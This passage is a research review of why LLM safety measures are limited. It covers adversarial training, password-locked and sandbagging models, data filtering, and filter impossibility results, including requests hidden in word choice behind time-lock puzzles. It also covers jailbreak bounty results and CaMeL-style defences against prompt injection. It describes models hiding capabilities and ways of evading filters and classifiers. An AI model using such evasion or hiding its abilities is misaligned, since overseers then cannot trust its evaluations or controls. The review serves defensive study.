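The layer computes everything it did before and adds a multiple of $u$, whose size depends on how far $a$ points in the direction $v$. With $s=3$, the layer adds $2.4u$ for an unsafe input with $v^\top a=0.8$, but only $0.06u$ for a safe one with $v^\top a=0.02$. Jain and colleagues found a similar change, though with a few directions instead of one. It acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones, and its additions lay mostly in directions that $W$ rarely produces. This split the activations into a safe and an unsafe cluster. A single direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in the unsafe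 cluster, compared with 12% in the safe one.

They also tested whether $\Delta W$ causes the refusals. Adding more than the full $\Delta W$ made the weakest of their three training methods more robust without harming performance on safe inputs. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed similar clusters on 500 instructions in ordinary language. Inputs that defeated the safety training had activations close to those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

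This is literally suppression, since the old computation remains and the training adds a correction for inputs the model classifies as unsafe. But most of the evidence comes from small artificial models, and later training methods may change the weights more thoroughly. Which inputs trigger the correction depends on what it generalises from, and the result can be uneven. In an informal test from January 2026, a Llama 3 model went along with insider trading in over 85% of runs on a widely published test prompt, but in only about 1% of runs on much shorter versions with the same meaning.

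### Training against vectors instead of words

Adversarial training tries to make this generalisation more even. At each step it searches for the version of a request that makes a harmful answer most likely, and then trains the model to refuse that version. A search over text is slow, so Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, search over vectors. Let $x$ be a harmful request with embedding vectors $E(x)$, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful answer. Their method minimises

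$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\right].$$

The perturbation $\delta^*$ is chosen to make $\hat y$ as likely as possible while moving each token's vector by at most a distance $\epsilon$. The first average rewards the model for refusing despite the perturbation. The second average, over ordinary questions $q$ with good answers $a$, keeps the model from refusing everything. Finding one perturbation takes 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for the text-based method this replaces.

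Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so a model that refuses for all vectors within $\epsilon$ of a request also refuses for every text whose vectors lie within that distance. But the region that training covers may contain no text other than the original request, because the bounds in these experiments were only 5–10% of the average length of a token's embedding. If two embeddings of average length are at right angles, as unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, or 14 to 28 times the bound. Replacing a single word would then go beyond the bound. Adding words also takes a text outside the region, because the perturbation moves existing vectors and doesn't add new ones.

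Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness even within the bound, because the search takes only ten gradient steps and may miss the worst perturbation, and training covers only a sample of requests. It covers even less of the prefixes described by the universality theorems, which contain many additional vectors, some of them very long, so a model can pass every test of adversarial training and still be universal.

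Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the training protects against text, and the results are encouraging. The training made all five models more robust on average against text attacks. One version of the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack tried on a sample of 40 harmful requests, though another kind of attack still often succeeded against two models trained with the method above. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to vectors and robustness to text among versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to only four data points.

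Later research tries to explain why the protection carries over. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, prove that a larger perturbation radius in training lowers a bound on the model's error under attack. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches its inputs in different directions. If the largest is 2, a change of length 0.05 in the input moves the embedding by at most 0.1, so training with a radius of 0.1 covers it. But their proof is for transformers without softmax that fit linear relationships to examples in the prompt, and the inputs are real vectors, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, unlike words. Still, a penalty on the spread of the singular values, motivated by the theory, gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness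 in tests on six language models.

Other researchers have widened the set of perturbations. *MixAT* (2025) combines vector perturbations with changes to the text itself, which directly addresses the gap between the two. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes methods that also perturb the vectors in intermediate layers, where a prefix acts too. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), there is theoretical and practical evidence that training against added text of one length protects against quadratically longer additions. If that scaling held exactly, training with 20 added tokens would protect against additions on the order of 400 tokens.

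How much usefulness a model loses depends on the training settings. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma, ranging from very robust models that had lost all usefulness to slightly more useful models that were less robust than the original. Standard benchmarks can miss this loss because they often leave out normal chat formatting. An earlier model, trained against text attacks, did well on such benchmarks but refused to tell a story when asked in a chat. It had partly learned to recognise the grammatical style of the harmful training requests instead of their content, and Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models.

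### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

A model that never shows an ability may lack it or merely not use it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it performs well on typical inputs for the task, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well. A prompt is not reasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. For example, a test of whether a model can translate single French words may ask it to act as a professional translator but may not give it a dictionary.

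They then built password-locked models, which answer as well as they can if the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions, and tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

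One demonstration can't teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. Fine-tuning can therefore test whether training has removed an ability or only suppressed it. This test works less well when good demonstrations aren't available. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to score answers, recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so produced few correct solutions to reinforce. In a small artificial task, recovering the ability took two to four times as many examples when models were locked from the start of training as when they were locked by fine-tuning.

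These experiments also show that a prompt can exist and still be very hard to find. The password is a prompt that restores everything, but if it consists of eight random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{36}$ possibilities. Fine-tuning avoids this search. However, the experiments do not compare fine-tuning and prompting fairly. Greenblatt and colleagues did nothing to make the lock resistant to clever prompts, so they consider their models poorly suited to testing prompting methods.

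Later work suggests that such locks can be bypassed without changing the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports partly recovering hidden abilities by changing only what the model reads, without demonstrations or training. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions, changing a model's internal activations while it runs did as well as fine-tuning in eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A prefix also changes activations, but it can't set them as freely, so it might not work as well.

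All of these locks are artificial. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability because of goals that emerged in training or because they reason about their situation. Recovering an ability by fine-tuning on a few examples is strong evidence that it was only hidden, but failing to recover it leaves open whether the ability is absent or better hidden.

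### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested removing knowledge related to biological weapons by preventing models from learning it in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtered the training text for some of them, and measured the knowledge with a public set of harmless proxy questions. Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two keywords from a list. The strong version discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final stage. A weaker version sent the flagged documents from the final stage to a trained classifier and discarded only 4.96% of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

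The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning showed no noticeable decline. O'Brien and colleagues also used a multiple-choice version, but multiple-choice scores can mislead. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the original question set.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning much better than the locked ones. Their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards added after pretraining fail within several hundred steps or fewer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard they tested themselves, trains a model so that its internal vectors for unwanted content point in unrelated directions. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers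 fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, but the same training taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

One would expect this difference if fine-tuning uncovers suppressed knowledge but has to teach removed knowledge from scratch. The protection is still limited because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the lack of suitable text to be the greater obstacle, since the proxy questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

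The researchers also tried optimised vectors inside the network, which are closer to a prefix than to fine-tuning. These raised the filtered models' scores in the multiple-choice format but not in the format without visible alternatives, so they may have improved test-taking more than knowledge. The universality theorems don't predict that such vectors would restore the knowledge, because the vectors were tuned on 32 questions whose answers don't contain the answers to the rest.

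### Putting the missing knowledge into the prompt

The most direct test of the two positions was an open-book exam. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial with the abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, which showed that they could still use knowledge that was missing from their weights.

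This refutes the broad claim that a prompt can't give a model anything it did not learn in training, but not the narrower claim that prompts only draw on learned skills, because the filtered models had learned reading skills from the rest of their data. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, the models still don't possess the knowledge, since the abstract plays the role of the dictionary. The result also lends little support to universality in trained models, because finding an answer in a short passage is far easier than computing an arbitrary function.

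A harder test would use passages that contain only part of the answer, where the rest depends on background knowledge that the filter removed. If filtered models then did much worse than unfiltered ones, removal would limit what a prompt can achieve even when it supplies relevant documents. This matters for judging the danger of giving a filtered model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a model offers limited help, because a person could use the same tool directly. That is true if the person can understand the search results, as the design of these questions assumed, but it is less convincing for technical papers that only an expert could follow.

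Filtering alone didn't stop the models from using the abstract in the prompt to answer correctly. When the researchers added circuit breaking, the filtered models resisted doing so. The weights can therefore block the use of information in the prompt. A believer in universality could reply that some other prompt might have worked, and testing one prompt per question isn't enough to rule that out. No defence in the study withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract in the prompt.

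Filtering held up against fine-tuning but not against a passage in the prompt, and circuit breaking did the opposite. Together they performed best across the attacks in the study. A company that keeps its weights private could also make use of filtering's weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

### Tendencies are harder to remove than facts

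Filtering training data seems to work less well for behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic and other harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt with a few examples could still bring out the behaviour. They hypothesise that filtering works better for specialised facts because these are precise and come from a small part of the training data, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text.

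The same problem arises with agents. An agent that makes payments needs the same knowledge for a legitimate transfer as for a fraudulent one, so a developer has no separate body of text to leave out of the training data. Training can only suppress this kind of harm, and the behaviour expectation bounds of Wolf and colleagues apply wherever suppression leaves a persistently bad component behind.

O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the final training stage and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In many cases the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions even rose, perhaps because the false documents familiarised them with the vocabulary and made the correct options easier to guess.

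How well removal works in stronger models is an open question. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, had no training in following instructions, and performed worse than other open models of similar size. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter let through. The fine-tuning test could detect this if the model recovered the subject from far fewer examples than a model learning it from scratch.

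## What the limits mean for prompt filters and other safeguards around the model

Training cannot remove every ability that a developer wants to keep from users, so developers also place safeguards around the model. Besides prompt filters, they use output filters, which check the reply before the user sees it. Neither kind changes the model, so both help only if they detect harmful text.

### What a filter can tell from a text

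*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic from semantic filters. A syntactic filter checks a text's characters, for instance by looking for words on a list. A semantic filter judges what the text means or does, which is usually what developers care about.

Their first argument concerns programs, which language models can both read and write. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the user's files if it finds one. To judge whether this program is harmful, a filter would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, unsolved since 1742.

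Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem also allows for a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify. Such a filter lets no harmful program through, but it also blocks many harmless ones.

Their second argument holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its reply in any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded harmful text is as harmful as the original if the user can decode it. Suppose there are four possible replies, A, B, C and D, and only D is harmful. If the code swaps A and D, a reply of A means D. To stop the harmful reply, an output filter without access to the code has to block A as well, and by the same reasoning B and C, so it must permit either every reply or none.

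This result assumes that the filter sees only the reply. A filter that also reads the user's input may notice the instructions for the code, and Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result doesn't cover such filters. Real models also make more mistakes when the exchange is disguised. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions and disguised the exchange in two ways. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one disguise and to 49% with the other.

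A user can also combine permitted replies into something forbidden. A filter that checks each reply separately can't account for what the user will combine it with, and syntactic filters have this problem too. However, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to put them together. At the extreme, someone who assembles a text from single letters must already have the text, so they learn nothing from the model. The risk is greatest when a person knows the overall plan but can't produce the parts.

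Very restrictive filters avoid most of these problems. Glukhov and colleagues describe one that permits only approved templates, such as a request to schedule a meeting with blanks for the names and the date. With 1,000 reply templates, each reply conveys at most 10 bits beyond what goes into the blanks, and the developer can check every template in advance. If inputs also have to come from a fixed list and the model always answers the same input in the same way, a lookup table could replace the model, and most of what makes a language model useful is lost.

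### Prompts that a fast filter cannot read

A filter usually has much less computing power than the model it protects. If it had as much, the developer could use the filter in place of the untrusted model, and would also have to ask what keeps the filter safe. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any source of varied, innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones.

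The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a chosen number of steps to solve. The best-known kind uses the function

$$f(n,r)=r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes and "mod" means the remainder after division. Take $n=33$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. Someone who knows only these numbers has to square ten times and keep the remainder after each step, which gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows that $33=3\times 11$ can use a shortcut. The powers of 2 repeat after $(3-1)(11-1)=20$ steps, and $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, so the answer is $2^4=16$. With very large primes and a large $t$, the shortcut stays fast, while the long way takes as much time as the puzzle's creator wants.

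In the proof, the solution to the puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The prompt hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in its choice of words. Choosing at random among four equally suitable words takes two random bits, and encrypted bits can replace them because they look random to anyone without the key. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

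The model is a special construction, as in the universality theorem. Nothing suggests that training on text teaches a model to look for hidden bits in a user's choice of words. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but they point out that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves used such a weakness to steal more than 60 million dollars from the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Ball and colleagues' theorem still rules out a general method for making any untrusted model safe by putting a fast filter in front of it.

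Ball and colleagues also prove versions of this result for stronger filters, which can run for any polynomial amount of time. In these versions, the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it. An honest developer wouldn't build such a model, but someone who tampered with its training might.

A filter could also rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. Replacing some words with synonyms would destroy the hidden bits in the simple scheme above. But Ball and colleagues show that a hidden request can survive rewriting if a watermark (an invisible mark in generated text) can survive the same edits. How much rewriting helps therefore depends on how thoroughly the filter can change a prompt without changing its meaning.

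Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters is weaker than it first appears. It covers filters that run for longer than the model, but the harm in the output is hidden behind a puzzle that takes exponentially long to solve. A reader without the secret primes couldn't solve it any faster than the filter could. Ball and colleagues are concerned with outputs whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan, and they accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A recipe for a weapon is closer to the easy case, because its user has to be able to understand it.

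### Steering the model and the filter at once

Many filters are themselves transformers that read the user's text, so a user might be able to steer them too. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested a filter built on the small language model DistilBERT. The filter recognised every harmful prompt in the test, but after the researchers added 20 tokens chosen to mislead the filter, it labelled all the prompts safe.

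A prompt that gets past the filter is useful to an attacker only if it also makes the main model produce the harmful output. One theorem might prove that some prompt gets past the filter, and another that some prompt steers the model, but there may be no prompt that does both. Suppose a model gives harmful replies only to prompts of more than 50 words, and a filter blocks all prompts of that length. The combined system then gives no harmful replies, even though some prompts get past the filter and others would make the model produce harmful output. To rule out such protection, a universality theorem would have to cover the filter and the model together, and the theorems about single transformers don't.

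According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt makes an AI system disregard them. The proof builds on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The claim can only apply to systems that still answer some requests, since no prompt gets past a filter that blocks every input. The proof gives no method for finding the prompt. To make the search harder, Vassilev wants developers to look for such prompts continually and update the guardrails after each discovery. He also wants them to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

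### A guarantee against a limited amount of added text

No useful filter can stop everything, but a filter can come with a guarantee against certain changes to a prompt. Kumar and colleagues provide such a guarantee with a procedure called erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and appends up to $d$ tokens to get it past a filter. The procedure checks the whole input, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, checking again after each, until it has erased $d$ tokens. It blocks the input if the filter flags any of these versions.

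If the attacker has added 12 tokens, the version with 12 tokens erased is exactly $P$. The added tokens have no influence on that check, however cleverly the attacker chose them. If the filter recognises $P$ as harmful, the procedure must therefore block the longer prompt. Write $F(P)=1$ if the filter flags $P$, and $EC$ for the verdict of the whole procedure. For harmful prompts drawn from any collection, and for every addition $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

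$$\mathbb{E}\,[EC(P+\alpha)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(P)].$$

For $d=20$ the procedure makes 21 checks, and its guarantee covers all of the about $10^{90}$ possible additions of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

Testing the filter on unaltered harmful prompts is enough to find its guaranteed detection rate. The rate was 92% for a filter that used Llama 2, tested on 520 prompts, and 100% for one that used DistilBERT, tested on 120 prompts from the same collection.

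The extra checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged a safe prompt 1% of the time and the errors were independent, 21 checks would flag $1-0.99^{21}$, or 19%, of safe prompts. In the experiments, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Errors on nearly identical texts are far from independent, and Kumar and colleagues had also trained DistilBERT to recognise shortened safe prompts as safe.

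The guarantee becomes expensive when the attacker can put the added tokens elsewhere. For an input of 100 tokens, up to six of them added, the number of checks is:

| Where the added tokens may be | What the procedure erases | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 6 tokens | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | Every block of 1 to 6 tokens | 586 |
| Scattered anywhere | Every combination of 1 to 6 tokens | About 1.27 billion |

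Checking for up to six scattered tokens with DistilBERT took 28 seconds per test prompt. A faster variant, which checks a random 30% of the versions with tokens erased from the end, detected over 90% of the altered harmful prompts and took 0.03 seconds per prompt, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

Erase-and-check thus protects a filter from being steered by added text, as long as that text is short and separate from the request. It does not help if the attacker rewords the harmful request, or if the filter misses the request in its original form. It also works poorly against longer additions. At 20 tokens per sentence, the 18 sentences in the earlier example of Wolf and colleagues' theorem come to 360 tokens. Covering additions of up to this length at the end of a prompt would take 361 checks. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, 97% of safe prompts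 would trigger a false alarm.

### Anthropic's classifiers

The most extensive published tests of filters come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to check inputs and another to check outputs. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training generated examples of each kind, which the researchers translated and reworded for variety. The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and it can stop the reply midway.

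They then paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works for most harmful requests in a field. A prompt that works for a single question matters less, because making a weapon takes many steps and a non-expert needs help with nearly all of them. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model would give.

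The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this and submitted 113 reports. None had acceptable answers to all ten questions, though nine had answers to more than six. One had seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

However, the version that human testers tried to break refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked 95% of a set of automated attacks involving chemical weapons questions, while the model alone blocked 14%. The human testers had not tried to break this later version, so the results don't show that either version was both robust and practical.

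Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later addressed this. They found that running the input and output classifiers separately created weaknesses, so they replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the reply together with the conversation. This filter can see what the user asked the model to do with its reply, a case that Glukhov and colleagues' strict result does not settle.

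To save computing power, they then screened exchanges with a classifier that needs little computation and passed only the suspicious ones to a second classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal vectors by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for harmfulness. The model computes these vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final decision combined its score with that of the second classifier.

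In these tests, a serious vulnerability was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
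| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no one found a universal jailbreak that got the final system to answer all eight questions. The system clearly uses less compute than the previous generation, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but the chance of finding at most one would still be 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

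A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests. If ten of the million requests were harmful and the filter caught them all, 98% of the refusals would still affect innocent users. That share is tolerable when the only consequence is a refused answer, but a single refusal would be a poor basis for closing an account.

The probe also falls partly outside the theorem of Ball and colleagues, which concerns filters without access to the model's internals. Their constructed model must decrypt the hidden request before carrying it out, so its internal vectors contain information that the prompt conceals from a fast filter. A linear probe might still fail to recognise that information, and a user who can steer the model can also influence the vectors the probe reads.

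### How much effort an attack takes

Developers and governments also measure directly how long it takes to find a prompt that defeats the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat their safeguards for certain malicious requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, from minutes to several hours. The Institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

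The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the type of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the Institute's work, the speaker reports that a universal attack took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few categories. A single robustness figure for a model can therefore be misleading.

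More recent evidence is mixed. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the Institute's testers had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure is not comparable with the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's test, because the models and topics were different and a few specialists with their own tools may work much faster than many volunteers.

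The research organisation FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four models, which makes the models easier to compare. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided combinations of publicly documented techniques. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field.

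| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | With expert guidance | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The same theorems apply to all four models, so they can't explain a gap of this size. Most of it must come from what developers have built into and around the models. But FAR.AI calls its test a floor, since it used only known techniques. Even for random combinations of those techniques, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% after 1,000 attempts without a success. If one model refuses, an attacker can also try another.

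The danger of a jailbreak depends on more than how long it takes to find. Once somebody has found a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness, so six hours of expert work might serve thousands of people. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a scale that rates a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A prompt that only yields what other tools already offer gets a zero for capability gain. The scale focuses on cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it while the draft is open for comment.

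### Limiting what users can send

Besides using filters to try to recognise bad prompts, an operator can restrict all prompts, for example by length, whatever their content. At the earlier estimate of 15 bits per token, a 100-token prompt carries at most 1,500 bits. In the construction by Petrov and colleagues, the smallest head that the theorem covers needs 18 numbers for each control point. At 16 bits per number, 1,500 bits are enough for five control points. A length limit therefore works well against the prompts in the universality theorems, because those prompts have to contain the target function.

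A limit on prompt length does much less against elicitation, which takes only about 20 bits of evidence for a behaviour with a weight of one in a million. The limit must also cover the entire conversation and any documents the model reads; otherwise a user can supply the rest of the prompt in later messages. An assistant with such a limit could not summarise a report or work on a large program.

Restrictions on the type of input have a similar effect. If a service accepts only text, its users can send only hard prompts, and the universality results for prefixes no longer apply directly. This restriction doesn't avoid the theorems of Wolf and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues, which are about ordinary text.

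Approved templates offer stronger protection if the contents of the blanks never reach the model. The model then receives only approved prompts, so an existence theorem is relevant to the service only if one of those prompts is harmful.

### Limiting who can use the model

The theorems also assume that a person with harmful intentions can send prompts to the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to give only a few organisations access to Claude Mythos because the model was good at finding weaknesses in software. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that OpenAI later said it would share similar technology only with a limited group of partners.

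Restricting access works even if the model is universal and has no filter, because people who can't send prompts can't send the right one. But all the theorems still apply to anyone who has access, including dishonest employees and people using stolen credentials. Outsiders' text can also still reach the model indirectly, for example in an email that an honest customer's agent reads.

Restricting access to a model shuts out people who would have used it for legitimate purposes. Many software maintainers, for example, could have used Mythos to find and repair weaknesses. Restricted access can also reduce outside scrutiny. According to The Indian Express, the AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that received access to Mythos for safety tests.

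Less drastic restrictions can make filters more effective. Cunningham and colleagues counted one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against their final system. If every attempt looked suspicious and the operator closed an account after 100 of them, an attacker working at that rate would need almost 2,000 accounts to find one. A prompt that defeats the safeguards would still exist, but finding it would be much harder. Monitoring an account over time might also reveal someone collecting the parts of a forbidden answer through permitted requests, although a patient attacker could spread the requests over several accounts or companies.

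### Permissions that the model cannot change

For agents, a stronger safeguard than trying to block bad text is a separate program that decides what the agent may do. A prompt that takes control of the model then still doesn't control its tools. Glukhov and colleagues outlined such a system in 2023, based on older models of computer security. Every user, document and tool has a level of trust, and a tool carries out instructions only from sources trusted at least as much as the tool itself. The difficulty is that a model may follow instructions in an untrusted document it reads.

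CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by using two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A quarantined model processes untrusted data but has no access to tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and checks permissions before each tool call.

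Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from a supplier. The privileged model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email contains hidden instructions to forward the user's files, the quarantined model may follow them, but the program has no step for forwarding files, so the model can at most return a false amount or account number.

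Separating the models is not enough, because a false account number would still send the money to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL attaches to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. When the plan calls for a payment, a policy written as ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the payment. For instance, the policy could deny any payment to an account number that comes from an email and is not already in the user's list of suppliers. The same mechanism can keep a confidential document from going to a recipient who is not allowed to read it.

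This design doesn't depend on the quarantined model resisting its prompt. Even if an outsider's text could make the model compute any function, which is the worst case of the universality theorems, the interpreter would still apply the same policy to the output. The theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't affect the design either, because the policy checks where a value came from and doesn't need to detect a hidden message in the text.

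The protection depends on how good the policies are. If the supplier is on the list but the email gives an inflated amount, a policy that checks only the account number allows the payment. Permitted actions can also combine into a forbidden one, just as permitted pieces of text can combine into a forbidden text. A limit of $100 per payment doesn't prevent 50 payments of $100 unless the policy also limits the total. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking the whole plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. For example, a rule might forbid any payment before the user's confirmation.

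Some tasks fit this design badly. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the privileged model can't write a complete plan without reading the email, and reading it would defeat the separation. The number of tasks lost therefore depends on how often the agent must read untrusted text before it can choose the right next step. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents ordinary tasks along with hidden malicious instructions, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks while task performance stays comparable. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several cooperating agents, calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

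CaMeL treats the user's request as trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a user who wants the agent to do harm with tools they are allowed to use. It also doesn't stop a model from giving dangerous information to the person who asked for it. A chatbot that only answers questions makes no tool calls that could be blocked, and the text it writes may itself be harmful.
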